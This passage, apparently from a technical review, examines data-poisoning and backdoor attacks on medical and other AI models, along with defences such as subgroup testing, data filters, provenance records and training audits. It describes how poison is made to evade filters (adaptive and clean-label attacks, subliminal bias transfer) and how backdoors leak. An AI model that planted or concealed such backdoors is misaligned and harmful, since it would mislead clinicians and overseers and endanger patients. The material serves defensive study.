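The checker would be less useful in practice than these figures suggest. The supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* also gives the checker's overall accuracy, 78.1%. Together, the three numbers imply that about 71% of the test passages were harmful and that the checker wrongly flagged roughly 56% of the harmless ones. In ordinary use, most passages are harmless. If 50 in 1,000 were harmful, the checker would catch 46 of them but raise more than 500 false alarms, and staff would soon stop reading the warnings.

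Most of the trouble seems to come from extracting facts from prose. When the researchers skipped that step and fed in triplets taken from the graph, half of them scrambled to make them false, the F1 score rose to 99.3%. Language models better than GPT-4 now exist and should narrow the gap.

Better extraction won't help with errors that the graph cannot represent. A triplet can correctly record that a drug treats a disease even when the patient is allergic to it or the dose is ten times too high. Advice can also do harm by omitting something, which leaves no claim to look up. The sepsis model's "no alert" is the extreme case, since it contains no medical statement.

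### Poisoned advice about real patients

Two earlier papers described related attacks. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* used breast cancer as a test case for poisoning language models that work with clinical notes. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* describes planting false biomedical facts by altering 1.1% of a model's weights, without touching the training data. The researchers checked the result on 1,025 such facts and found that performance on other tasks held up.

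Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, studied advice about individual patients. They fine-tuned models on 1,000 discharge notes from an intensive-care database and tested them on another 200. The attacker wanted the models to discourage COVID-19 vaccination, recommend a dangerous drug combination (ibuprofen with the blood thinner warfarin), and order unnecessary scans. The poisoned training answers included a plausible medical justification. The table shows how often two of the models made each recommendation on the test notes after fine-tuning on clean or fully poisoned answers.

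| Recommendation | GPT-4o, clean | GPT-4o, poisoned | Llama-3.3 70B, clean | Llama-3.3 70B, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 vaccine | 99.5% | 20.4% | 100.0% | 12.9% |
| Dangerous drug combination | 0.5% | 60.2% | 5.5% | 94.5% |
| Ultrasound | 49.5% | 97.0% | 36.3% | 100.0% |
| CT scan | 75.0% | 92.0% | 73.6% | 97.0% |
| X-ray | 71.5% | 98.0% | 87.6% | 100.0% |
| MRI | 45.5% | 97.0% | 46.8% | 98.0% |

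These are old models, but the newer ones in the study were no more resistant. The attack does need a lot of poisoned data. Its effect grew with the poisoned share of the fine-tuning data, and for CT scans and X-rays it levelled off only when that share reached about 75%.

On MedMCQA, GPT-4o scored 73.6% after clean fine-tuning on the vaccine task and 69.9% after poisoned fine-tuning, a gap of nearly four standard errors, though Yang and colleagues describe the difference in benchmark scores as negligible. The model with the poisoned scan recommendations scored slightly higher than its clean version on all three benchmarks. A buyer has no clean version to compare with, and nobody would reject a medical model for scoring 70% instead of 74%.

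Here too, a test of the right task would have exposed the attack at once. These models give bad advice about ordinary patients without needing a trigger, and 200 notes are enough to show vaccine recommendations falling from 99.5% to 20.4%. The tester only has to ask about vaccines and know what a normal answer is. Knowing what is normal can be hard, though, because unpoisoned models differ widely. Before any fine-tuning, GPT-4 recommended the vaccine for every test patient and Llama-2 70B for 8% of them.

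When there is no reference to compare against, testers can reword a question and check whether the advice changes. When Yang and colleagues reworded the prompts, the attack success rate for fine-tuned GPT-4o fell by an average of 43 percentage points. In an adaptive attack, where the poisoned training data already included reworded prompts, rewording lowered the rate by only about 10 points for GPT-4o and not at all for Llama-3.3.

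### Poison aimed at one group of patients

An attacker may instead target a whole subpopulation, such as everyone on dialysis. Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020) introduced these attacks in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*. *Fragile Giants* (2024) places them between attacks that degrade the whole model and attacks on specific, known cases.

Average accuracy barely changes when a poisoned model fails only on a small group of patients. Suppose 500 of 10,000 test patients develop sepsis and a clean model catches 400 of them. Two hundred of the test patients are on dialysis, and 20 of those develop sepsis, of whom the clean model catches 16. The poisoned model catches none of the 20 but otherwise performs the same. Overall accuracy falls by 16 cases in 10,000, or 0.16 percentage points. The share of sepsis cases caught falls from 80% to 76.8%, a drop that chance could explain in a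 sample of 500 cases.

If the tester reports dialysis patients separately, the attack is obvious because the model has missed all 20 cases. Testing by subgroup can therefore expose an attack, provided the tester picks the right subgroup and it contains enough patients. The rule of three also applies within subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes for drug trials, but n is the number of patients in the subgroup. A perfect score on 200 patients is consistent with a failure rate of up to 1.5%, fifty times the bound for the full test.

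The number of possible subgroups quickly becomes too large to test reliably. Ten yes-or-no characteristics divide patients into 1,024 combinations, with about ten test patients in each. A tester who checks a thousand groups at the usual 5% significance level should also expect around 50 false alarms. It may help to start with the groups that are easiest to attack. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) finds that vulnerability varies widely between subgroups of a standard benchmark dataset. But the attacker may target a particular group even if it is hard to poison.

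A gap between groups doesn't prove that anyone tampered with the data, since unpoisoned models treat groups differently too. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) reviews work in which error rates on medical questions rose above 30% when the prompt described a patient as poor or homeless. A hospital would want to fix such a gap whatever its cause.

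Artsi and colleagues also describe a test design that yields more information from each case. Omar and colleagues gave nine language models 1,000 emergency-department cases, each with 32 different sociodemographic profiles and the same clinical details. Any change in a model's advice on a case must then come from the profile or from the model's ordinary randomness. Labels identifying patients as LGBTQIA+ led the models to recommend mental health assessments six to seven times as often as was clinically justified.

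The same design could test for poison tied to an insurer, a hospital or a postcode, none of which should affect a diagnosis. It works less well for dialysis or a common drug, because these legitimately change a patient's risk and the tester can't say how much the advice should change. Attackers can choose such features deliberately. The attacks in *SCOUT* (2025) use ordinary health-care vocabulary as triggers. If 1% of patients take the trigger drug, a test of 10,000 patients will include about 100 of them, and the bad advice given for them will look like ordinary error until someone sorts the results by drug.

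### What testing does catch

Testing is still useful. Ordinary accuracy figures can reveal an attack that degrades the whole model, as well as large effects on common inputs, like those in the experiments by Yang and colleagues. Kaur argues that critics of safety benchmarks often overlook this. A clean result on 520 prompts is substantial evidence that a model's harm rate is 0.5% rather than 1%, because it multiplies those odds by about 14. But it barely helps to distinguish a rate of 0.05% from 0.1%, as it multiplies those odds by only 1.3.

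Backdoors can also change how a model behaves on inputs without the trigger. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored language models with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters. Average scores on four general benchmarks stayed within about 2.5% of those of matched clean models. On one of the four, TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular falsehoods, scores moved by up to 10%. Backdoors that made the model hostile in tone or towards a named person raised the score, while backdoors that switched off its refusals lowered it. Most testers wouldn't investigate a rise in measured truthfulness, and they couldn't detect one without a clean version of the same model for comparison.

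Two of the models with a backdoor designed to suppress refusals complied with 23% and 45% of harmful requests even without the trigger, enough for an ordinary safety test to reject them. A backdoor can also respond to triggers it wasn't trained on. One that Hughes and colleagues trained on phrases for Joe Biden also responded to the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama, with success rates of up to 97%. In a hospital, a backdoor trained on one drug might respond to a whole class of drugs, which would make it more dangerous but also easier to find by accident.

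An attacker can try to stop the leaks by penalising any change in behaviour on clean inputs during fine-tuning, as Hughes and colleagues did with some models. Backdoors that altered the model's tone mostly survived, responding to the trigger about 68% of the time and leaking about 3% of the time, excluding the largest model tested, which broke. Backdoors against refusals mostly failed to take hold, with an average success rate of 9%. Leakage is therefore a useful sign when a tester finds it, but a careful attacker can sometimes avoid it. Testers who search for the trigger do better than those who wait for it to turn up, but such searches are a separate method from ordinary testing.

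### Test sets from 2026

*Learning When to Trust Medical Knowledge* (2026) presents what it calls a poisoning benchmark for clinical reasoning. Misleading evidence cuts accuracy on exam questions from 85.7% to 33.3%. But that evidence is in documents the model reads while answering, not in its training data, so a good result would not be evidence that a model has no backdoor.

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, comes closer to what a hospital needs. Kaplan fine-tuned models on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of answers that were subtly harmful. One of them, Qwen3.5-9B, can write out its reasoning before it answers, and an operator can switch this off. The other, Llama 3.1 8B, has no such stage. This is how often they gave harmful answers to medical questions that were not in the training set:

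| Harmful share of training answers | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.4% |
| 25% | 0% | 8% | not tested |
| 50% | 0% | 25% | not tested |
| 75% | 2% | 42% | 26% |
| 90% | 4% | 51% | 40% |
| 100% | 7% | 54% | 53% |

The true rates are higher, because the AI judge recognised only 77% of answers known to be harmful. The two Qwen columns come from the same weights. A supplier who tested the half-poisoned model with reasoning on would have found no harmful advice, but a hospital that later switched reasoning off to save time would have got harmful advice in a quarter of answers. Even a few hundred tokens of reasoning hid most of the change. The test has to use the hospital's settings, and a cautious buyer would ask for results with reasoning on and with it off.

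Kaplan also measured how small a change the tests could detect, which few evaluators do. One set of questions tested whether the model would seek more resources or access than its task required, and harmful medical training worsened the models' results here too. With 30 questions, each in six wordings, Kaplan could reliably detect drops as small as about 3 percentage points for Qwen with reasoning on. For the models whose answers varied more, the smallest detectable drop was 6.5 to 11 points, and detecting a 5-point drop would take 50 to 140 questions. A supplier who reports "no change" should be able to state the smallest change its tests could have detected.

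These doses are large. In Abtahi and colleagues' scenario, an insider controls at most 20% of a hospital's fine-tuning data, less than the lowest share Kaplan tested with reasoning off. The harmful answers also had no trigger, so the experiment shows how to measure a general shift in advice but does not test backdoors.

Publishing a test set gives attackers another way to poison a model. Developers want high scores, and other people offer them training data that is supposed to raise them. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) shows that both the benchmark and the data offered alongside it can carry a backdoor. A supplier who fine-tunes on such data may improve the model's score while also poisoning it. A hospital is safer testing on its own patients' records, provided the supplier has never had them.

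## Can the poison be filtered out of the data?

Testing finds poison only when the tester happens to ask the model about something the poison affects. Removing the poison before training would avoid that problem. A filter gives every training example a suspicion score and discards the examples with the highest scores. Because the developer doesn't know what an attacker planted, each filter depends on an assumption about how poison differs from clean data. An attacker who knows the assumption can try to make poison that violates it.

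### What the filters look for

The simplest filters remove outliers. They treat each record as a point in space, with one coordinate per feature, and discard points too far from the average of their class (all the records with the same label). Others measure the distance to a point's nearest neighbours, or how badly a model trained on the whole dataset fits the point. As *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) points out, these methods work only if poison lies far from clean data. That assumption is reasonable, since poison that closely resembles clean data shouldn't change the model much. But in medicine the most unusual records often belong to patients with rare diseases, and a model trained without those records will give poor advice about such patients.

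Backdoor poison can look normal in the raw data, because the trigger may be a single pixel. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, looked instead at a network's internal representation of each example, the list of numbers that one of its later layers computes. A network trained on poisoned data learns to treat the trigger as strong evidence for the attacker's label, which pushes the representations of all the triggered examples in the same direction. The filter trains a network on the suspect data, finds the direction v along which the representations of a class vary most, and scores each example by how far it lies along v:

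τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̄) · v)²

R(xᵢ) is the representation of example i, and R̄ is the average for its class. The developer discards the examples with the highest scores and retrains. In tests on small photographs, 250 poisoned images in a class of 5,000 made the network misclassify about 90% of triggered images. The filter removed most of the poison, often all of it, and brought that rate to within 1% of a clean network's. A related method, activation clustering, sorts the representations of each class into two groups and discards one group if the two separate clearly.

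Tran and colleagues prove that their filter can separate poison from clean data if the squared distance between the two groups' average representations is at least 6σ²/ε, where ε is the poisoned share of the data and σ² is an upper bound on each group's variance in any direction. For the proof to apply, the averages must be about 11σ apart if 5% of the data is poisoned, and about 1,550σ apart if 250 examples in 100 million are. The filter may still work at smaller distances, but the proof gives little assurance for pretraining, where a tiny share of poison can be enough to compromise a model.

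Influence tracing starts from a bad output and works backwards. Suppose someone notices that the model is wrong about a patient x. For each training example z, the developer estimates how much the loss on x, measured against the correct answer, would change if they retrained without z:

change ≈ (1/n) · ∇L(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here n is the number of training examples, and H is a matrix that describes how the training loss curves around the current parameters. A large negative value means z pushed the model towards the mistake. But as Tran and colleagues note, the method doesn't directly apply to backdoors, which cause no errors on ordinary inputs. It also estimates the effect of removing only one example, and removing one of 250 poisoned records may change almost nothing.

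Recent work tries to extend the idea. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) traces a loss of safety back to the training data. *TraceGuard* (2026) searches collections of captioned images for groups of examples that could jointly have the influence an attack requires, so it doesn't need a bad output to start from. It suppressed a variety of attacks across 19 configurations, but it also flags examples in datasets with no poison and remains weak against adaptive attacks.

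For text, a developer can also ask a language model to read every training example and reject anything suspicious. This works only if the harm is visible in the text.

### How a filter can limit the average damage

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, asked what the worst possible attack could do to a model trained on filtered data. Suppose the filter accepts only points inside a region F. A poisoned point that gets through can't have a larger loss than the worst point in F, which gives an approximate limit on the model's average loss on new cases:

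average loss ≲ L_clean(θ) + ε · max L(f(x, θ), y), with the maximum taken over (x, y) in F

L_clean(θ) is the average loss on the clean training data, and ε is the number of poisoned points divided by the number of clean ones. The limit holds for any parameters θ. Training finds the parameters with the lowest total loss on the clean and poisoned data together, so the trained model's total can't exceed the total for θ. Losses are never negative, so the trained model's loss on the clean data alone can't exceed that total either. If the clean loss is 0.05, the attacker adds 3% poison, and the highest loss on any point the filter accepts is 2, the limit is 0.05 + 0.03 × 2 = 0.11. Without a filter, a single poisoned point could have an unlimited loss, so there would be no limit.

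The argument assumes that the dataset is large enough for loss on the clean training data to be close to loss on new cases, and that the filter does not discard clean points that matter to the model. The proof also requires a convex loss, one with no local minimum worse than the global minimum, which rules out neural networks. Calculating the limit requires clean data, which a developer who fears poisoning may not have. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore recommend using the limit to compare defences at the design stage, not to guarantee a model in use.

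The limit varied greatly between datasets. With 30% poison, no attack could push the error above 7% for telling handwritten 1s from 7s, or above 10% for telling dogs from fish. On film reviews, 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23%. The review data had 89,527 features, one per word, and most were irrelevant to whether the reviewer liked the film, so the accepted region left plenty of room for harmful points.

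These filters used the true averages of the clean classes. When Steinhardt and colleagues calculated the averages from the poisoned data instead, as a real developer would have to, 30% poison shifted them so far that the error on the digits reached 40%. The digits were still safe with 5% poison or less. A hospital consortium could guard against this by verifying a modest set of records and fitting the filter to those.

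### Poison built to pass

In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018), the same three researchers, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, then designed poison to get past five outlier filters, each of which discarded 5% of every class. None of the earlier attacks they tried could do this.

Researchers placed the poisoned points close together, so that each had near neighbours and looked normal to a filter that measures isolation. For common linear models, they proved that an attacker can do as much damage with all the poison in two places, one for each label, as by spreading it out. Other filters measure distance from the class average. A small cluster can't move that average much, so the researchers searched for the most harmful points that these filters would still accept. Adding 3% poison, about 124 emails, raised the error of a spam detector from 3% to 24%. The same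 percentage raised the error on film reviews from 12% to 29%.

Koh and colleagues assumed the attacker knew the clean data, the training procedure and even the test set. Their attack shows that automatic outlier filters are weak, but a human reviewer might have spotted the poisoned emails, which were word counts that might not correspond to any readable message.

The digits barely suffered from these attacks either. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* that datasets are hard to poison when the classes are compact and far apart, and when the attacker has few extreme points to choose from. A model's accuracy before an attack is a poor guide to how much poisoning will harm it. The attack raised the error of a census model by only 3.2 points, from 21.5%, but raised the spam detector's from 2.9% to 34.8%.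 With outlier filters in place, the spam detector's error still reached 28.8%. Early sepsis resembles many other illnesses, so hospital data is probably more like the emails than the digits.

### Correct labels in the wrong place

Human reviewers are good at noticing a photograph of an aeroplane with the label "frog". Clean-label poison gives them nothing of the kind to notice. In the attack described by *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018), the attacker wants the model to mistake one particular aeroplane for a frog. The attacker starts from a real photograph of a frog, b, and makes tiny changes to produce a poisoned image p that minimises

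‖φ(p) − φ(t)‖² + β‖p − b‖²

Here t is the target aeroplane, φ gives the network's internal representation, and β balances the two terms. The second term keeps the image looking like a frog, so any reviewer would consider the label correct. The first term moves the image's representation close to the aeroplane's. Training then shifts the boundary between the classes to put the poisoned frog on the frog side, and the nearby aeroplane ends up there too. The aeroplane never appears in the training data. *Deep k-NN Defense against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (2019) describes a version in which several poisoned frogs surround the target.

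In the sepsis consortium, an attacker could submit records of patients who did not have sepsis, with laboratory values altered slightly until the model represented them like the intended victim's record. A doctor who checked the labels would find them all correct. The experiments here used images, where thousands of pixels can change invisibly, and a record with a few dozen meaningful numbers leaves less room for unnoticed changes. The attacker also has to know roughly how the network represents its inputs. According to *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019), networks represent inputs differently, which makes the attack harder. But it is easier if the developers build on a public model that the attacker can download.

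A poisoned image of a frog sits among aeroplanes in the network's representation, so a defender can look for examples whose labels disagree with their neighbours'. This fails if the attacker adds enough poison to outnumber the clean neighbours. Filtering by spectral signatures can do worse than picking images at random. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), whose poisoned images also had correct labels, 100 of 800 images were poisoned and the filter flagged 135. For most pairs of classes, it found none of the poisoned images, while picking 135 at random would have found about 17. *SAGE* (2026) uses verified records to remove three kinds of clean-label poison from datasets.

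### When the attacker knows the filter

Filters look best against attacks that nobody designed to evade them. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, tested four filters that compare internal representations. The strongest, SPECTRE, is a later relative of spectral signatures. The poison was normally 150 images, and the figures are averages of three runs:

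| Attack | Success, no filter | Poison removed by SPECTRE | Success after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch on the image | 99.9% | 100.0% | 0.8% |
| Faint overlay | 89.0% | 96.4% | 5.7% |
| Clean-label | 93.6% | 100.0% | 1.6% |
| Adaptive overlay | 76.5% | 6.9% | 69.0% |
| Adaptive patch | 97.5% | 0.0% | 94.8% |

The adaptive attacks left the correct labels on some of the triggered images, so the network had to learn to combine the trigger with the rest of the picture instead of relying on it alone. They also used weak or partial triggers in training and the full trigger only afterwards. Together, these changes mixed the poisoned representations with the clean ones. The attacks evaded the filters with modest amounts of poison, but with 1,000 poisoned images the filters began to detect it again. *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning* (2019) reports a similar result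 against activation clustering, where attack success after filtering rose from 1.7% to 76.4%, but that attacker also controlled the training.

Some filters for language models have worked well. *GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) calculates the gradient that each fine-tuning example produces at the model's output layer and measures how evenly its strength is spread over different directions. Clean examples mostly reinforce a few directions, while poisoned ones produce a wider spread because they train the model on both the task and the backdoor. With 10% of the data poisoned, the filter found every poisoned example and cut the attack success rate to 0% in all 16 combinations of four datasets and four attacks. On one of the datasets, the reported scores imply that the filter also discarded 8% to 10% of the clean examples. All four attacks taught the model to add a malicious link to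 its answers, which is much more conspicuous than a slightly different drug recommendation.

Subtler poison gets through filters. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) told one language model to love a target, such as the United Kingdom or Catholicism, and had it write brief answers to everyday questions. They deleted every answer with a detectable reference to the target and fine-tuned other models on the rest, which included answers as ordinary as a temperature conversion. Those models then tended to name the target when asked for their favourites.

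A language-model judge caught at most 5.8% of the poisoned examples, even though the researchers gave it a full description of the attack, including the target. The same kind of judge caught every example of several older attacks. After the judge filtered the data, GPT-4.1 named Catholicism in 66% of its answers, compared with 64% when the researchers discarded a random tenth of the data. Having another model paraphrase every answer lowered that rate only to 44%. A classifier trained on real samples of the poison stopped only one attack out of four.

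This attack requires control over far more of the data than the attack by Souly and colleagues, which used 250 documents. Most of the datasets were entirely poisoned, and the effect depended on the poisoned share, so 2,000 poisoned examples in 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 in 10,000. Naming a favourite is also very different from giving bad medical advice. The danger is greatest for a hospital that buys a whole fine-tuning dataset from one supplier, especially if a language model wrote it. Smaller amounts of other kinds of poison can also escape detection. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026), 100 poisoned examples designed to make a model leak private training data were mixed with 5,040 clean mathematics problems, and most of the anomaly detectors and language-model judges found none of them.

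Triggers that are ordinary words raise a more basic difficulty, because legitimate words can affect a model in the same way. *SCOUT* includes a filter that trains a temporary model and measures how strongly each word pushes it towards the label the attacker wants. This could expose a drug name that someone has turned into a trigger, but it could also flag the name of a drug given for septic shock, which rightly pushes a model towards predicting sepsis. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues that without strong assumptions about the data, no method can tell a trigger from a natural feature. Its example is the tennis ball, which works as a trigger in a standard image collection although nobody planted it.

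### What a 99% filter leaves behind

Suppose a pretraining dataset contains 100 million documents, 250 of them poisoned, and a filter catches 99% of poison while wrongly flagging 0.1% of clean documents:

- clean documents discarded: 99,999,750 × 0.001 ≈ 100,000
- poisoned documents left: 250 × 0.01 = 2.5

Only about one flagged document in 400 is poisoned, so people can't realistically read all the flagged documents to find out whether an attack took place. The developer can discard them instead, since losing 0.1% of the data hardly matters. Discarding would lose far more data at a higher false-alarm rate. The basic judge of Draganov and colleagues, which was given no information about the attack, flagged 7.8% of clean examples, which would be 7.8 million documents here. With a smaller dataset, staff could check the flagged records by hand. If 250 of the consortium's 50,000 records were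 poisoned, the 99% filter would flag about 300 records, of which about 50 would be clean and the other five-sixths poisoned.

In the experiments of Souly and colleagues, even 100 poisoned documents failed to plant the backdoor, so the two or three remaining here would be harmless. A filter that caught 60% of the poisoned documents would have been enough against that attack. An attacker could respond by planting 25,000 documents so that 250 survived. At the inclusion rate that Graf and colleagues estimated, this would take about 19 million attempted comments instead of 190,000. It would also raise the number of flagged documents by a quarter, which a developer who tracks that number might notice.

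Other attacks can succeed with much less poison. When Qi and colleagues applied spectral signatures to one older attack, the filter removed only 63.5% of the poison, yet the attack's success rate fell from 95.3% to 1.1%. With clean-label poison, the filter removed 94.4%, but the attack still succeeded 40.8% of the time. If that attack used the usual 150 images, about eight were left. An attack on a single patient may need only one poisoned record, so a filter that misses two or three could still fail to protect that patient.

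The 99% detection rate is also the least reliable number in the calculation, because it applies to a filter tested against a particular attack. If the filter caught only 5.8% of the poisoned documents, as the fully informed judge did, 235 of the 250 would remain. A supplier who quotes a detection rate should therefore say which attacks it was measured on and whether the designers of those attacks knew about the filter.

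A filter can still make a mathematical certificate more useful. If the filter judges each document separately by a fixed rule, the attacker's changes reach the model only through the documents that pass. A certified radius of 12 on the filtered data would then cover an attack that got two or three poisoned documents past the filter. This reasoning fails if the filter compares documents with each other, as most of the methods above do, because poisoned documents can then also change which clean documents it discards.

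## What do records of where the data came from prove?

A filter checks the content of each training record, which a careful attacker can make look normal. Provenance records instead document where the data came from and how it was handled. If the sepsis consortium can show that all 50,000 records came from its twenty hospitals and that nobody altered them on the way, it can rule out tampering by an outsider in transit, but not by the clerk, who changes records before they leave the hospital.

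### From a file to a signed model

The usual starting point is a cryptographic hash, a short code that a standard formula computes from a file. Changing one laboratory value in one record produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash as the first. A hospital can compute and publish the hash of its 2,500 records when it exports them, and the consortium can compute it again on arrival. If the two match, the file hasn't changed. The check takes almost no computing time, but it fails if the attacker can replace both the file and the published hash.

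A digital signature prevents that. The hospital keeps a secret key and publishes a matching public key. It signs the hash with the secret key, and anyone can use the public key to confirm that the signature was made with the secret one. The signature shows who vouched for the file, as long as nobody has stolen the secret key.

A manifest lists each file and its hash, so one signature can cover a whole collection. It is more useful if it also records processing steps. The consortium's manifest might list the twenty hospital files, the program that removed patients' names, and the combined file it produced. An auditor with all of these can rerun the program and check that the output has the listed hash.

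Finally, the developers can hash the trained model's weights and sign a statement that these weights came from a particular training run on the data in the manifest. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from an industry group, distinguishes integrity claims, that a model file has a certain hash, from provenance claims, that a certain process made the model from certain inputs. Both end with the words "as attested by identity A". The buyer can check an integrity claim by recomputing the hash, but has to take the developers' word for a provenance claim, because the signature proves only that they made it.

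### What suppliers and governments do now

Signing a model's files is easy, and some suppliers already do it. An open-source project released version 1.0 of its signing tool in April 2025 (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*). According to the Coalition for Secure AI, NVIDIA has signed every model it has published in its own catalogue since March 2025. The coalition advises developers to sign a model as soon as training ends, because an insider could tamper with the weights before publication.

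Signing the files protects a hospital from a download site that swaps the model for another one, but it provides no information about the training data. The coalition treats signing as the lowest of three maturity levels, and only the highest includes detailed statements about how the developers made the model. When the guide appeared, the signing tool did not yet support those statements. A supplier can also sign a poisoned model, and the coalition warns that a signature doesn't guarantee that a model is robust.

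Governments have concentrated on inventories. A software bill of materials lists a program's components so that users can quickly check whether they are running a component later found to be faulty. In May 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the G7 (2026), working with the European Commission, published minimum contents for an AI version. These include hashes, the author's signature, the model's lineage and the provenance of its datasets, according to a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis, *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026).

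An inventory can be incomplete. According to TechInformed's *SBOM guidance adds detail but no test for missing components*, the minimum requirements in the updated US-led guidance for ordinary software don't include confirming that an inventory is accurate and complete. An AI supplier could train on an undeclared dataset and produce a correctly signed bill of materials that omits it.

The NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), which US agencies wrote with counterparts in Australia, New Zealand and the UK, gives the most detailed government advice on the data itself. It recommends that developers sign the original data, have each person who changes it sign the new version, and record every change in a ledger that allows additions but no deletions. Before each training run, developers should verify the database's certificate and abort the run if the check fails. A hospital consortium could do all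 of this with existing software.

Some of the document's other advice is weaker. The agencies suggest buyers require a formal certificate that a supplier's data is free from known compromised material, but a supplier who never looked for such material could honestly sign one. They also suggest adding clean data to outnumber a small amount of poison, so that the model "forgets" it. Results from Souly and colleagues suggest that this offers little protection against a backdoor.

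The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), a related joint document on AI supply chains that the agencies revised in March 2026, emphasizes checking more. Its summary of changes includes new advice to quarantine and test data before using it internally, and to test whether models behave as expected.

### Did the model learn from anything else?

None of these records proves that a model's weights came only from the declared data. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) describes a simple way to exploit this, in which a developer trains first on a private dataset and then on the declared one, so the final weights depend partly on data that the records don't mention.

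The gap also affects mathematical certificates. If the supplier computes a certificate from the declared data but delivers a model that was also trained on other data, the proof is valid only for a different model from the one the hospital received.

The most direct check is to train the model again. This is realistic for the sepsis model, since training on 50,000 short records takes little computing power. An auditor with the data, the code and the random settings could repeat the run and compare the weights. If no single auditor is acceptable to everyone, several parties can each run the training and refer any disagreement to a referee. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, note that this works if at least one party is honest.

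Repeating the training run is far too expensive for a large language model. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposed a cheaper audit called proof-of-training-data. The supplier gives the auditor the data, the code and a series of checkpoints saved during training. The auditor then tests whether the declared data could have produced those checkpoints.

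One part of the method makes it hard to invent a false history. Training uses a random seed, a number that determines the model's starting weights and the order in which it sees the data. Choi and colleagues require the supplier to compute the seed s from the data itself:

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r)

H is a hash function, d₁ to dₐ are the training examples, ∘ joins the hashes end to end, and r is a short random number that the supplier picks. Changing one example changes the seed, which reshuffles the entire dataset, so a dishonest supplier can't start from the finished weights and construct an innocent dataset that would have produced them. The rule also blocks a known attack that steers a model by choosing the order of its training examples.

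Another part relies on the fact that models briefly overfit to whatever they have just seen. For an example d and a checkpoint W, the auditor calculates

M(d, W) = average loss on held-out examples − loss on d

If the supplier trained on d between two checkpoints, M should jump at the later one. An auditor can use this to detect fabricated checkpoints and to find data that the supplier claimed to use but skipped. The auditor can't detect secretly added data this way, because they can't test undisclosed examples.

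To catch additions, the auditor has to retrain part of the model. The auditor starts from one checkpoint, trains on the declared data up to the next checkpoint, and compares the result with the supplier's, allowing for small differences caused by hardware. Choi and colleagues tried this on GPT-2, an old language model with 124 million parameters, which they trained on 8.8 billion tokens in 18 segments. They secretly added 5% extra data, taken from computer code, to one segment. The weights moved unusually far in that segment, and retraining it confirmed the deception. Choi and colleagues also confirmed the memorisation effect on public models with up to 1 billion parameters.

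The tests based on seeds and memorisation add only 1.3% to the computation needed for training, but they are the ones that can't find secret additions. Retraining one of the 18 segments adds about 5.6%, and even then the poison could be too small to notice. The 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used come to about 420,000 tokens, or less than 0.1% of one segment. The smallest addition that Choi and colleagues tried was nearly sixty times larger, and Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot yet detect inserted backdoors.

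The method also doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, a common part of post-training, because the model generates its own training material as it goes and the supplier can't compute a seed from data that doesn't exist yet. And the auditor sees the supplier's data, code and weights, which many suppliers would refuse to allow.

### Checking every update

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) record the whole training run instead of a few checkpoints. At each update, their software makes compact fingerprints of the data and of the weights before and after, and adds them to a signed chain. The fingerprint after one update must match the fingerprint before the next, so the trainer can't swap in other weights between updates without detection. The software also repeats a random 1% of updates to check that the declared data produces the recorded result.

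The chance of catching at least one of k falsified updates is then about 1 − 0.99ᵏ, assuming that repeating a falsified update always exposes it. That chance is 92% if an attacker spreads 250 undeclared documents over 250 updates, but 1% if all 250 documents go into one update. Choi and colleagues used updates of about 490,000 tokens, which is large enough to hold all the documents, though one update might not be enough to create a backdoor. Liu and Sharma report near-certain detection of any meaningful amount of poisoning, but they spread their test attacks uniformly through training. A buyer who fears a concentrated attack would want the software to repeat far more than 1% of updates.

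The overhead is low. For models with up to 2 billion parameters, training took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory. The main weakness is that the checking program runs on the trainer's own machine. Liu and Sharma scramble its code and assume the trainer can't forge its behaviour or extract its secrets, but a determined supplier with full control of the machine has plenty of time to try.

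Trusted hardware replaces this assumption with trust in a chip. Some processors can run a program in a sealed area that the machine's owner can't read or alter, and sign a statement identifying the program. If the program also hashes its inputs, the statement can link the weights to the data. Xia and colleagues describe this approach as fast, which makes it attractive for large models. But the buyer has to trust the chip's manufacturer and hope nobody finds a flaw in the sealed area.

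### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

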